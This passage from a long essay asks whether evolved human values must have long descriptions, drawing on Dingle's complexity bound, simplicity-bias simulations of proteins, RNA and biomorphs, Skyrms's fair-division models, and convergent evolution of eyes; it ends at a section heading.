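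The first term is often tiny even when the set is huge, as with "all strings of n digits". But some sets need long descriptions. Dingle gives the example of M strings picked at random, which take about Mn bits to list. The second term can also be small, since many of the equations of physics are short programs. When both terms are small, the best candidate must have a short description, because its rank, the number 1, takes almost no bits to specify.

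The inequality sets the same limit on the top candidate's description length whether that candidate reached first place by design or through many accidents.

### Selection that stops early

Dingle illustrates the bound with strings scored by their number of ones. The highest-scoring string of 1,000 digits is all ones, and a program that is given the length needs only a few more bits to print it.

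A crude model of selection can find this string. Start with 1,000 coin flips. Choose a site at random and change its digit, keep the change if it increases the number of ones, and repeat. On average the search goes like this:

| Changes tried | Sites still wrong | Random bits in the history | Bits needed to describe the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 17,000 | 464 |
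| 3,900 | 10 | 40,000 | 78 |
| 6,800 | 0 | 69,000 | Almost none |

The third column counts the original coin flips plus about ten bits for every random choice of a site. This measure of the accidents in the string's history grows throughout the search, while the string's description gets shorter.

The string in the second row is less simple. With 900 of the 1,000 ones in place, it has nearly the highest possible score, but it still takes log₂ C(1000, 100) ≈ 464 bits to say which sites are wrong. Which sites those are depends on the coin flips and the order in which the search happened to try the sites, not on the problem itself. In Dingle's inequality, these bits appear in K(r|n). Every string with fewer zeros ranks higher, so the rank r has roughly 464 binary digits.

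This happens only if the wrong sites are unpredictable. A string with a zero at every tenth site has the same score but a very short description, so a poorly ranked string can have a long description but doesn't have to.

### A target with a long description

A different scoring function counts the sites at which a candidate agrees with a target string T, produced by 1,000 coin flips. The same search finds T after about 6,800 tries, just as it found the string of ones. This time, describing the winner takes about 1,000 bits, even though the optimization is complete. That length comes from the scoring function, which contains T, so K(f) is also about 1,000 bits.

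A string that disagrees with T at 100 random sites also takes about 1,000 bits to describe. Dingle's inequality gives an upper limit of about 1,464 bits, but the actual length is lower because a program can always write out a 1,000-digit string in full. A perfect match and a flawed one therefore have about the same total description length, but they differ in conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string when given T as input. That length is almost zero for the perfect match and 464 bits for the flawed one.

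A complicated scoring function can also have a simple optimum. Suppose each of the 1,000 sites has a random positive weight, written in ten bits, and a string's score is the total weight of the sites where it has a one. The function takes about 10,000 bits to describe, but the best string is still 1,000 ones, because every weight is positive. The random target is different because it has ones at some sites and zeros at others, in no pattern.

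### Two sources of length in evolved values

To apply the inequality to human values, let X be all the systems of motives that a brain of a certain size could have. Let f be the number of gene copies that a system would have left in ancestral conditions, and let r be the rank of the system that humans actually have. Because X includes systems that our ancestors had no realistic way of evolving, restrictions due to ancestry appear as a worse rank, and X itself stays fairly simple. A long description could then come from either f or r.

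One is the ancestral environment. Although selection favors genes according to a single quantity, f need not be simple. To calculate f, a program has to work out how many copies each system of motives would leave, which requires representing which foods were nourishing, which animals were dangerous, how long children stayed helpless and how groups treated cheats. Drives tuned to all these facts might need a long description, just as T does. But those details would not be accidents of selection, because selection could arrive at them from many starting points, given the same conditions and enough time. The assignment of 100 people to 100 jobs has a long description for the same reason.

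The other source is unfinished optimization, which leaves room for historical accident. If further evolution might produce pure fitness maximizers, as Yudkowsky allows, humans are still some way from the top of the ranking. Pure fitness maximizers would need no separate drives, so their motives could have a short description even in a complicated environment, just as the string of ones has a short description even when the weights are random. Some of the length of Frankena's list would then come from K(r|n). The same would be true of general goodwill, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how it arose.

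The complexity thesis would be true whether the length of the description came from the environment or from unfinished optimization, but only unfinished optimization would make it true for the reason the evolutionary argument gives. If the length came from the environment, a program with a good model of ancestral life could describe human values with few extra bits. The program would also need a record of the evolutionary accidents, or access to actual people, if the length came from unfinished optimization.

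Unfinished optimization could plausibly contribute a lot. Suppose that describing X and f takes 10,000 bits and describing human values takes a million. The rank must then supply about 990,000 bits, so the number of possible systems that would have outperformed ours in ancestral conditions has at least roughly 990,000 binary digits. Selection could still have worked well, because in a very large set of candidates, something can perform well and have an astronomical number of superiors. For example, roughly 2^464 strings outrank the one with 900 ones, yet that string has 90% of the highest possible score. So even though human motives served our ancestors well, they may not have a short description.

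The division between environment and accident is not perfectly sharp, because other people were part of the ancestral environment. Whether punishing cheats or winning arguments is advantageous depends on what everyone else does. Similarly, once most people in a country drive on the left, driving on the left is the best choice for each of them, even if the custom began by chance. The old accident has become part of f, and following the custom is optimal. If human social motives contain many independent conventions of this kind, some of K(f) comes from historical accident too.

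### What the bound leaves open

A candidate with a short description need not be a good one. In the example with ones, the lowest score belongs to 1,000 zeros, which are just as easy to describe as 1,000 ones. Dingle points out that this is true in general. Given n, the size of a simple set takes few bits to specify, so the last rank takes as few bits as the first. Simple candidates can also have middling scores, as the string "0101…" does with 500 ones, the average number. So if human values turned out to be simple, that alone wouldn't show that selection had perfected them.

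Something with low Kolmogorov complexity can also look complex. Dingle notes that an optimum with a short description could in principle appear random, as the digits of π do. He expects this to be uncommon in nature because ordinary physical objectives are unlikely to contain a universal computer that could generate such patterns, though he mentions chaotic systems as possible exceptions. Human values could also be an exception, if a short rule generates a miscellaneous list like Frankena's. Dingle's result gives no particular reason to believe this, but we can't rule it out by looking at the list.

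Dingle deliberately ignores running time. For strings of 1,000 digits, the program in the proof has to score 2^1000 candidates. The string of ones also has a fast program, but many optima may not. For human motives, the program would have to simulate ancestral life under every possible system of motives. This resembles re-running evolutionary histories, which Arbital excludes from its version of the thesis. So even if selection had reached the optimum of a simple problem, Arbital could still be right that no *usable* short specification of human values exists.

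Dingle also concludes that two different problems are more likely to have the same best solution if their scoring functions are simple than if they are random. If both functions are random, the chance that the same 1,000-digit string is best for both is one in 2^1000. If both are simple, both winners must have short descriptions. Suppose that means 20 bits or fewer. Fewer than 2.1 million strings qualify, so if each is equally likely to win, the chance of a match is better than one in 2.1 million. That is still small, but far higher than one in 2^1000. In simplified computer models of proteins, for instance, the regular folds are among the most stable, the fastest to form and the most robust to mutation. By the same reasoning, two lineages under different but simple pressures are more likely to end up alike than the number of possible outcomes suggests. This is an expectation to start from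 when nothing else is known about the two problems. It can fail if, for example, one score is the negative of the other, because the best candidate for one is then the worst for the other.

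## Simulations that start from chance and end in simple forms

Selection can only work on forms that mutation has already produced. Mutation changes a genome, and growth turns the genome into a body, much as a computer turns a program into an output. Biologists call the rule that links each genome to its result a *genotype-phenotype map*, where a phenotype can be anything from the shape of a molecule to a habit. If these maps resemble a computer running random programs, mutation should produce forms with short descriptions more often than forms with long ones, even before selection has any effect.

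### Why mutation reaches simple forms more often

Suppose a genome has 384 bits. One shape appears whenever 40 particular bits have certain values, whatever the other 344 are. A second shape appears only when 240 particular bits have certain values. Then 2^344 genomes produce the first shape and 2^144 produce the second, so a random genome is 2^200 times as likely to produce the first. Symmetric shapes often have this advantage, because one instruction can specify several parts of the shape.

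Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, rely on a general version of this argument. Let P(p) be the probability that a random genome produces phenotype p. Then

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where the constants a and b depend on the map and not on p. Here K(p) is an estimate of the phenotype's Kolmogorov complexity, usually from a compression program. The bound resembles one half of the coding theorem, but it covers maps that are much less powerful than a general-purpose computer. It requires that genomes far outnumber phenotypes and that the rules of the map stay short even when the phenotypes are large. The physics of folding molecules plausibly meets both conditions.

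This upper limit rules out phenotypes that are both complex and common, but a simple phenotype can still be rare.

### Protein clusters and sixteen-tile shapes

Many proteins work in clusters that assemble themselves when parts of the proteins' surfaces stick together. Johnston and colleagues analyzed 34,287 such clusters from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, and found that they fall into 120 patterns of bonding. They measured a pattern's complexity by the smallest number of different binding surfaces that could produce it. Among clusters of six proteins, the most common patterns needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetric, much more so than the full set of possible six-part patterns.

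Symmetric clusters might work better, so mutation may not explain their symmetry. To separate the two explanations, the researchers simulated evolution in a world where symmetry has no advantage. Each genome describes up to 16 kinds of square tile, with a label on every side, and tiles stick together where their labels match. The computer puts down one tile and keeps adding others at random until nothing more fits. A population of 100 genomes then reproduces with occasional mutations. Genomes leave the most copies if they build a shape of exactly 16 tiles, and none if the shape grows without limit or comes out differently each time.

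There are 13,079,255 possible shapes with 16 tiles, and all of them were equally fit. Only 17 belong to the two most symmetric classes; five have every symmetry of a square, and 12 look the same after a quarter turn but have no mirror symmetry. These 17 shapes made up about 30% of the outcomes. If every shape had been equally likely, one of them would have come up about once in 770,000 runs.

Selection explains why the winners had 16 tiles, but not their symmetry. When the researchers generated 100 million random genomes without selection, each 16-tile shape appeared about as often as it had in the evolutionary runs. The bias toward simple shapes persisted when they changed the mutation rate, the target size or the way they assigned fitness.

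The simulations are a good counterexample to the idea that an accidental history must leave a complicated result. Every run depended on many chance events, yet a large share ended in a few simple shapes. But roughly 70% did not, and none of the shapes is complex by the standards of the debate about values. Given a program that lists all the 16-tile shapes, 24 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, far fewer than the millions that human values are claimed to take.

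The evidence about real proteins is also less direct, because nobody can sample every genome that might have produced a protein cluster. Johnston and colleagues conclude that mutation is the main reason for the proteins' symmetry, partly because complexity and frequency are related in such a similar way in proteins and tiles. They admit that the match is probably so close partly by chance.

### RNA and the yeast cell cycle

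Researchers can check the map from sequence to shape in RNA, a chain of chemical letters that folds back on itself where letters pair up. Standard software predicts the pattern of pairs from the sequence. A chain of 30 letters has about three million possible patterns, but Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them in a database of working RNA from nature, and those were disproportionately compressible. Patterns that came up often among random sequences also tended to be common in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. For chains of 100 letters, which the researchers compared only by the broad arrangement of their folds, the correlation was 0.92.

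*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) cites a result for RNA chains of 126 letters, which have about 10^12 possible broad shapes. The 68 shapes that occur in a database of natural RNA are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. A random sequence would still be unlikely to do any particular job in a cell, so selection mattered a great deal, but the shapes it favoured were ones that arise easily.

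The third biological example in the 2022 paper is an existing model of the yeast cell-division cycle, which has 60 linked equations and 156 adjustable quantities, such as reaction rates. Johnston and colleagues varied these quantities at random five million times and recorded whether the concentration curve of one key molecule was rising or falling at each of 50 moments in the cycle. Simple curves were far more common than complex ones. The curve that real yeast follows was the simplest they found and the most frequent. This last result is weaker than it sounds, because each quantity stayed between a quarter and twice its real value, so the sample may have favored curves like the real one.

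### Biomorphs

The phenotypes in these examples are molecules or the rise and fall of a molecule's concentration. Martin and colleagues used biomorphs to study whether larger forms show the same bias. Biomorphs are branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins introduced in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Eight of a biomorph's nine genes set the lengths and directions of its lines, and the ninth sets how many times it branches. Dawkins bred them on a computer, choosing which offspring to keep, to show how much selection can achieve in small steps.

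Martin and colleagues computed the figures for all 46,118,408 genomes within a fixed range of gene values. At the resolution they used, the genomes produced about 9.8 million different figures. Some simple figures came from around 100,000 genomes each, while about nine million figures came from only two genomes each. Some simple figures were rare, but no complex figure was common, as the bound predicts.

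They also tested whether this bias can outweigh selection. In one simulation, the population began with a figure that could mutate into either of two fitter ones. Mutation produced the less fit of the two about 50 times as often as the fitter one. In most runs, the less fit figure took over before the fitter one appeared. Making the fitter figure fitter still could not have prevented this, because a figure's fitness has no effect on when it first appears.

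This result bears on Dingle's inequality, under which stopping optimization early can add many bits to the description of the outcome. Those bits are needed if the population stops at a typical inferior candidate. But if it stops at the first adequate candidate that mutation supplies, that candidate will often be one of the simpler ones, so the outcome may have a short description even though it is far from the best. Human motives could therefore fall well short of the optimum without that shortfall making them complex.

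The bias can still be weak overall. The nine million very rare figures with only two genomes each together account for about 18 million genomes, so a random genome has about a 39% chance of producing one of them. Most of the biomorphs that Dawkins printed in the book are complex and probably belong to this group. Figures within the group are all equally likely, and someone who selects patiently for an insect shape can get one.

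### Later confirmations and limits

Other models of growth have given similar results. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) lists the bias toward simple phenotypes among the properties that most genotype-phenotype maps share. It also cites a 2025 model of leaf growth, in which a bias toward simpler leaves could explain trends in the family tree of plants even without selection. Ard Louis is a coauthor of the other studies of simplicity bias described here, but this review comes from a separate group.

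The largest recent test extends the tile experiment to three dimensions. In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) generated a billion random sets of rules for sticking cubes together. Only 1.7% of the sets reliably built a finite object. About 10^14 different objects can be made from 20 cubes, and exactly one has all 48 symmetries of a cube. Among the rule sets that built a 20-cube object, roughly one in 30 built this fully symmetric one, and half built one of 29 objects, all symmetric.

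However, Agrawal and colleagues stress that random rules, like random programs, need not produce *mostly* simple objects, because complex ones are so numerous. The probability of the object with all 48 symmetries was within a factor of four of the combined probability of all the completely asymmetric 20-cube objects. For RNA folds of a given length, the total probability is highest at intermediate complexity. So this research gives reason to expect random products of growth to be simple far more often than a count of the possibilities suggests, but not to expect that any given one will be simple.

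Agrawal and colleagues also found that a shape that looks simple can be rare if it needs several kinds of cube. Four cubes in a square and four in a row have the same symmetry, but the square needs only one kind of cube, because each corner has the same role, while the row needs three. Of the seven possible four-cube objects, the square was the most common and the row the least. A row of 20 cubes needs 11 kinds, and an L shape of the same size needs 19, almost one for each position.

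The English description "a row of 20 cubes" is very short, and a program that prints the row would be short too. The description is long only when it is written as local rules for sticking cubes together. Similarly, a value that philosophers can state in a sentence, such as "maximize happiness", might still be very hard for genes to build into a brain, and something that genes build easily might take a lot of words to explain.

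### Brains and motives

Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakatrin Mundorf published a comment on the 2022 paper about asymmetry in the nervous system, where the left and right halves of the brain do somewhat different jobs. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues saw no reason to deny that such asymmetries are useful. They added that complex and asymmetric structures are common at every scale of biology, and that even protein clusters deviate slightly from perfect symmetry, partly because perfect symmetry would force chemical bonds into unnatural angles.

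They hold that mutation favors simple forms in general, while selection sometimes favors a particular complex one. This predicts that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, because rare and complex variants take longer to turn up. It also predicts that random mutations should tend to make existing structures simpler. Some evidence from teeth and leaves supports the second prediction, but the reply leaves open whether either holds for brains.

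Selection can therefore keep a complex form indefinitely, as long as simpler variants do worse. A complex set of drives could persist this way if each drive helped our ancestors survive or raise children. This is roughly the godshatter argument, and nothing in the simulations contradicts it.

These results may also not apply to motives. Johnston and colleagues warn that their argument may not hold when a great many genes each affect a trait slightly, because mutation may then push the trait about equally in all directions. Many behavioral traits are influenced by many genes in this way. Nor has anyone computed a map from genomes to motives, so we don't know how many genomes would give a creature one drive instead of fifty. The simulations weaken the assumption that accidents of mutation add up to a long description, but they don't estimate how long a description of human values would be.

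### Dividing a cake

Another group of simulations comes closer to values because rules of conduct evolve in them. In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms investigated where norms of fair division come from, using a game that the mathematician John Nash had described in 1950. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) explain and criticize his model in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*.

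Two players have a cake to share, and each demands a portion without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. In the simplest version, every player is born with a fixed demand of a third, a half or two thirds. Players meet at random and have offspring in proportion to the cake they win, and the offspring inherit their parent's demand.

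Let x be the share of the population that demands a third (modest players), y the share that demands half (fair players) and z the share that demands two thirds (greedy players). Their average winnings are:

- modest: 1/3
- fair: (x + y)/2
- greedy: 2x/3

When everyone is fair, each player gets half a cake. A modest newcomer would get a third and a greedy newcomer nothing, so the population stays fair. A population split evenly between modest and greedy players is also stable. Both kinds average a third of a cake, while a fair newcomer would average only a quarter. This population wastes a third of its cake on average because greedy players keep meeting each other.

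The starting proportions determine which outcome occurs. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, populations with randomly chosen starting proportions reach fair division about 62% of the time in models of this kind. That rate hardly explains why an equal split seems obvious to so many people.

Skyrms got a much stronger result by letting players meet their own kind more often than chance would allow. If a kind makes up a share p of the population, its members now meet each other with probability p + e(1 − p), where e measures the strength of the effect. This helps fair players, who do well together, and hurts greedy ones. In a population of modest and greedy players, the two kinds now do equally well when x = 1/(2(1 − e)). A few fair newcomers would meet each other with probability of about e and modest players with probability (1 − e)x = 1/2, so they would win

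(e + 1/2)/2

on average. This exceeds the 1/3 that everyone else is winning once e is greater than 1/6. Skyrms found that at e = 0.2, practically every population that began with all three kinds became entirely fair.

### Who meets whom

D'Arms and colleagues object that Skyrms gives little reason for this assumption. Relatives may live near each other and share genes, but Skyrms also wants the model to cover people who choose their strategies, and such people would not all seek out their own kind. Fair players have a reason to. Modest players get their third whoever they meet, and greedy players should avoid each other. The critics wrote their own simulation, confirmed Skyrms's results, and then changed who meets whom:

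| Meetings | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | Most starting points lead to fair division, but a substantial minority lead to the mix of modest and greedy |
| All three kinds favor their own (e = 0.2) | Almost every starting point leads to fair division |
| Only fair players favor their own (e = 0.2) | The mix is again a stable outcome |
| Fair players favor their own and greedy players avoid theirs, equally strongly | About 67% more starting points lead to the mix than in the row above |

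Skyrms's formula shows why the third row differs from the second. If greedy players no longer tend to meet each other, x stays at 1/2 and fair newcomers win (1 + e)/4. At e = 0.2 they win 0.3 of a cake, slightly less than the 1/3 that others get. They do better than the others only if e is above 1/3. D'Arms and colleagues also add a penalty for being choosy, which hurts fair players most when they are rare, because they then have trouble finding each other.

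Skyrms and the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander developed a different kind of model, in which players have fixed positions and deal only with their neighbors. In a typical version, each player copies whichever neighbor has done best. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* reports that fair division evolves considerably more reliably in this kind of model, and proves a sufficient condition for this to happen. *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* uses a model with neighbors to reply directly to D'Arms and colleagues.

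Models in which people bargain with their neighbors don't require an explanation of why anyone would seek out their own kind, because people who copy those nearby end up surrounded by others like themselves. A cluster of fair players then wins more cake than the mixed population around it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the correlation was arbitrary, but it doesn't fully meet the other half of the objection, because greedy players in these models can't leave to look for modest partners. D'Arms and colleagues point out that most real bargaining is between people who know each other, and so might know whom to exploit. Which model is better therefore depends on how easily our ancestors could choose their partners, which can't be determined from either simulation.

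### Equal division as a compact target

A *compact target* here means an outcome that has a short description and that many different histories lead to. Equal division seems to qualify. Its rule, "demand half," is very short, and well over half of random starting points lead to equal division even in the least favorable of Skyrms's versions.

But the players could never have evolved anything complicated, because the programmer gave them only three short rules to choose from. The rival outcome also has a short description. If players can make finer demands, there are more rival outcomes. For any demand d below one half, a population can settle into a stable mix in which a share d/(1 − d) of the players demand d and the rest demand 1 − d. If players can demand any number of tenths from one to nine, there are four such mixes besides the fair outcome. Given the rules of the game, a program can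 work out all five outcomes, and recording which one occurred takes less than three bits. Skyrms and the critics disagree about how contingent fair division is, but the outcome has a short description whoever is right.

The model also leaves out most of what makes fairness hard to describe. Elliott Wagner notes that in standard bargaining models the cake is a windfall. Nobody baked it, needs it more or has an earlier claim to it. When people differ in these ways, they often think an equal split would be unfair, so a full account of fairness has to specify which differences count and how much. These details might follow from a short principle, or each might be a separate fact.

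It also isn't clear that a tendency to demand half amounts to caring about fairness, since somebody might do it only to avoid ending up with nothing. D'Arms and colleagues have substantial doubts about the connection. Volkov's *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* discusses the related complaint that such simulations don't specify which part of morality they explain.

Even if Skyrms's account is correct, equal division is only one of several rules of cooperation that recur across societies, and fairness is only one entry on Frankena's list. If separate games each produced a short rule, the total description would still grow with the number of unrelated games. A thousand 20-bit rules with nothing in common would take 20,000 bits to describe.

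## Eyes and other traits that evolved more than once

Distant lineages sometimes evolve the same trait independently, which biologists call *convergent evolution*. Eyes are the usual example. In a simulation, the programmer decides what can evolve, so convergence among living things is stronger evidence that many histories lead to the same trait.

### How often eyes evolved

A widely cited 1977 survey concluded that light-sensitive cells had evolved almost from scratch between 40 and 65 times. According to *The new biology*, this view collapsed after researchers found in the 1990s that mutations in corresponding genes cause similar eye defects in fruit flies, mice and humans. The vertebrate version of the gene is *Pax-6*, and several other animal groups also use it to build eyes.

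The molecule that detects light has a common origin too. All animal eyes use opsins, proteins that hold a form of vitamin A that changes shape when light hits it. Nilsson explains in *The Evolution of Eyes* that animal opsins are so alike that they must have arisen only once, about 800 million years ago.

Organs that form images have a different history. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* that the last common ancestor of squid and vertebrates had no image-forming eye. Berger, Stoilova and colleagues (2026) infer in *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time* that eyes originated at least nine separate times among jellyfish and their relatives. Varney, Speiser and colleagues (2024) find in *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems* at least four origins among chitons,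 armored mollusks that live on rocks in shallow water. Together these make at least thirteen origins, not counting those of vertebrates, insects or octopuses. The total depends on how much an organ has to do to count as an eye.

These origins weren't fully independent, since the lineages started with opsins and many of the same developmental genes. But evidence from jellyfish counts against the idea that a common ancestor passed on most of the instructions for building eyes, which would make eyes a weaker example of convergence. In *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes*, Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared three lineages that evolved eyes separately and found that the genes active in their eye tissues were mostly different. Berger and colleagues also found that species that had evolved eyes separately shared no more adaptive changes in their proteins than other species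 did. The lineages seem to have inherited a way to detect light and some of the genes for building an eye, but not the design of the finished organ.

### Nilsson and Pelger's model

Some creationists in the 1990s argued that eyes could not have evolved, because the process would have taken longer than life has existed on Earth. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger answered them in 1994 with an estimate. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that their work was a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. It starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment, and improves the image in small steps:

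1. The patch sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions reaches different cells.
2. The opening of the cup narrows, which sharpens the image but makes it dimmer.
3. Part of the transparent filling becomes denser and starts to bend light, as a weak lens.
4. The lens becomes rounder, and densest at its center, until it focuses a sharp image on the retina.

Nilsson and Pelger divided this path into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and needed 1,829 of them. Multiplied together, these changes come to a factor of about 80 million. To be cautious, they assumed that only half of the variation in a trait is heritable, that its standard deviation is 1% of the average, and that selection is weak, with an intensity of 0.01. The change per generation is then

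0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or 0.005%. The number of generations n follows from

1.00005^n = 1.01^1829

which gives about 364,000. For an animal that breeds once a year, that's less than half a million years.

The estimate is "not precise in any way at all," Nilsson told The New York Times (2026), but it shows that there was plenty of time. The model covers only the shape of the eye, and real eyes also needed new proteins. The chitons provide a rough check. Varney and colleagues assume that a chiton generation takes three years, which would make 364,000 generations about 1.1 million years, and they estimate that the eyespots of one group of chitons evolved within seven million years.

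The model also illustrates how a trait with a complex origin can be simple to describe. A lineage that followed this path would go through thousands of small changes, and many other mutations would fail. But at the model's level of detail, the resulting eye is a cup, an opening and a graded lens, which a handful of numbers can specify.

### Simulated eyes with different tasks

Nilsson and Pelger laid out the route in advance. In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young, Nilsson and colleagues instead used a computer to search for one. Their simulated animals began with a single eye containing one light receptor. From one generation to the next, an algorithm varied the number of eyes, their positions and the number of receptors in each. Every animal learned from scratch, by trial and error, to use the eyes it had, and the algorithm based the next generation on the most successful ones.

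The researchers gave separate populations different tasks. One task was to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most of the animals given this task had seven simple eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. The other task was to pick out a food object among similar-looking poisonous ones, and the animals given this task evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The team ran each task five times with different random numbers.

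In a further experiment, only pupil size could change for 30 generations, and the pupils shrank almost to pinholes. The team then allowed mutations in the material that light passes through. Performance dropped at first because the material's early shapes were random, but these shapes gradually evolved into focused lenses, and the pupils widened again.

Like the tile simulations, this one could not have produced anything very complex. The genetic code can describe a little over 10^20 designs, so about 67 bits are enough to pick out almost any of them. The experiment adds evidence that the task largely determines the design. Both populations started with the same single eye and could gain eyes and change their positions. One difference besides the task was that eyes in the maze could add receptors only in a horizontal row, which may partly explain why they had so few. But that restriction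 doesn't obviously explain why one population had seven eyes spread around the body and the other had two facing forward. If the task matters as much in nature, a program given the task and the laws of optics needs few extra bits to describe an eye's basic design.

The results didn't match nature perfectly. The maze task resembled one that researchers use with honeybees, whose compound eyes have one receptor unit per lens, but the simulated animals evolved something closer to the unusual eyes of strepsipterans, a group of parasitic insects. Tiwary and colleagues suspect that their model leaves out some effects that make compound eyes successful.

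### What optics explains and what ancestry explains

Halving the width of a pinhole roughly halves the blur but also cuts the light to a quarter. A lens avoids this trade-off by focusing light from each point in the scene onto one point on the retina, even when the pupil is wide. The same optics apply to any animal, whatever its ancestors were like.

Optics also favors a particular kind of lens underwater. The front surface of the eye bends light very little there, so the lens has to do most of the focusing, and a sphere is best at that. But a sphere of uniform material gives a blurred image, because light passing near its edge focuses too soon. In 1854 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out that a sphere could avoid this if its refractive index, which measures how strongly it bends light, varied in a certain way with distance from the center. According to Physics Today, squid and some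 fish had such lenses millions of years before Maxwell. In squid, the lens proteins are densest in the middle.

The vertebrate retina faces backward, which optics doesn't explain. Our light receptors point away from the light, behind several layers of nerve cells. The nerve fibers run along the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which creates the blind spot. In an octopus, the receptors face the light and the fibers leave from behind. Nilsson traces the difference to development, in which the octopus retina grows from the skin and ours grows from the brain.

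*Neuroscience needs evolution* gives the usual explanation for this. Our distant ancestors' receptors pointed outward from a flat sheet of tissue, and when that sheet folded into a tube, they pointed inward. This did no harm in a small, nearly transparent animal. Later, selection could not turn the receptors around without wrecking the rest of the visual system's development.

Not everyone accepts that the inverted retina is an accident. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes funnel-shaped cells that can carry light through the nerve layers to the receptors, which would reduce the disadvantage of having those layers in the way. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) explores whether the inversion was unavoidable. The earlier history of vertebrate eyes is also unsettled. In 2026 Nilsson, Tom Baden and colleagues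 proposed that they came from a single light-sensitive organ on top of the head. An outside biologist told The New York Times that the idea was compelling but unproven.

In Dingle's bound, optics belongs to the scoring function, and a leftover like the backward retina belongs to the candidate's rank. Such leftovers may persist partly because they do so little harm. In *Cephalopod versus vertebrate eyes*, Nilsson, Johnsen and Warrant (2023) report many fundamental differences between the two kinds of eye, "with surprisingly small consequences for vision."

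### How much detail to describe

Whether eyes have a short description depends on how much detail the description must include:

| Level of detail | What the description has to cover | Do squid and fish match? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | An organ that forms images | Yes |
| Optical design | A round lens, densest at its center, with the retina curved around it | Yes |
| Layout of the retina | Which way the receptors face and where processing begins | No |
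| Cells and proteins | The type of receptor cell and the proteins in the lens | No |
| One individual's eye | The position of every cell | No, and neither do two squid |

A few sentences and numbers are enough for the first two rows, but the last row takes far more. A human retina has over 100 million receptors, so if each had only one unpredictable feature with two equally likely forms, recording those features alone would take over 100 million bits. Eyes are therefore a counterexample to the strong reading of the evolutionary argument only at the level of design. Copying a particular squid's eye exactly would still require plenty of detail left by its messy history.

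Chitons are an example at an intermediate level. Two of their lineages evolved thousands of tiny eyespots, and two others evolved hundreds of larger eyes with lenses. Both systems let the animal tell where light comes from in some detail, and species with different systems can live on the same rock. Varney and colleagues link which system evolved to the number of slits through which nerves leave the shell. The species with eyespots have at least 14 slits in the front shell plate, while most species with lensed eyes have 10 or fewer. In one lineage, the extra slits seem to have evolved before the eyespots.

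This is a clear case of path dependence, but the earlier event settled a group of features together. If we know how many slits a lineage had, we can guess fairly well which visual system it could evolve. So even after long histories, lineages can differ in fewer independent ways than a list of their differences suggests.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the citrate eaters

The best-known argument over how repeatable evolution is began with fossils from the Burgess Shale in Canada. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes Gould's prediction about replaying the tape of life: "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose work on these fossils Gould had praised, came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that only a limited number of designs work and that evolution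 arrives at them repeatedly. His examples include camera eyes, farming by ants, and the large brains of dolphins and apes. He concluded that humanlike intelligence was close to inevitable on a planet like ours.

They were partly talking about different levels of detail. Our species might be almost impossible to repeat even if some intelligent, social toolmaker was bound to appear. Examples can't easily settle the remaining disagreement, because a long list of convergences doesn't show how often lineages in similar conditions failed to converge. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use a beak and the aye-aye uses a long finger. "It's not useful just to keep adding to the two lists," Jonathan Losos says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*.

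Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can count the failures. In Lenski's experiment, only one of the twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to eat citrate. According to Blount and colleagues, the other eleven still lacked it after more than 65,000 generations.

The ability may have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already carried certain others. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this by restarting evolution from frozen samples of the successful population. If a single rare mutation were enough, old and recent samples would be equally likely to evolve the ability. But it never appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. It did appear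 in some later samples. So by about generation 20,000, some mutation had already made the new ability easier to evolve.

That result is good evidence for contingency, but it depends partly on the experimental conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They had left the bacteria for long periods with citrate as the main food, whereas Lenski's team moves its populations to fresh glucose every day. The trait evolved much more easily when selection for it was strong and steady than when selection was weak or intermittent.

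Across many such experiments, Blount and colleagues find that populations often match in fitness, less often in their traits, and even less often in their mutations. Convergence is also common among close relatives and less likely between more distant lineages. But Berger and colleagues found identical adaptive changes in the proteins of jellyfish whose lineages had separated more than 600 million years earlier. These changes were rarer between more distant lineages and weren't mainly due to shared traits such as eyes.

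### Motives that recur

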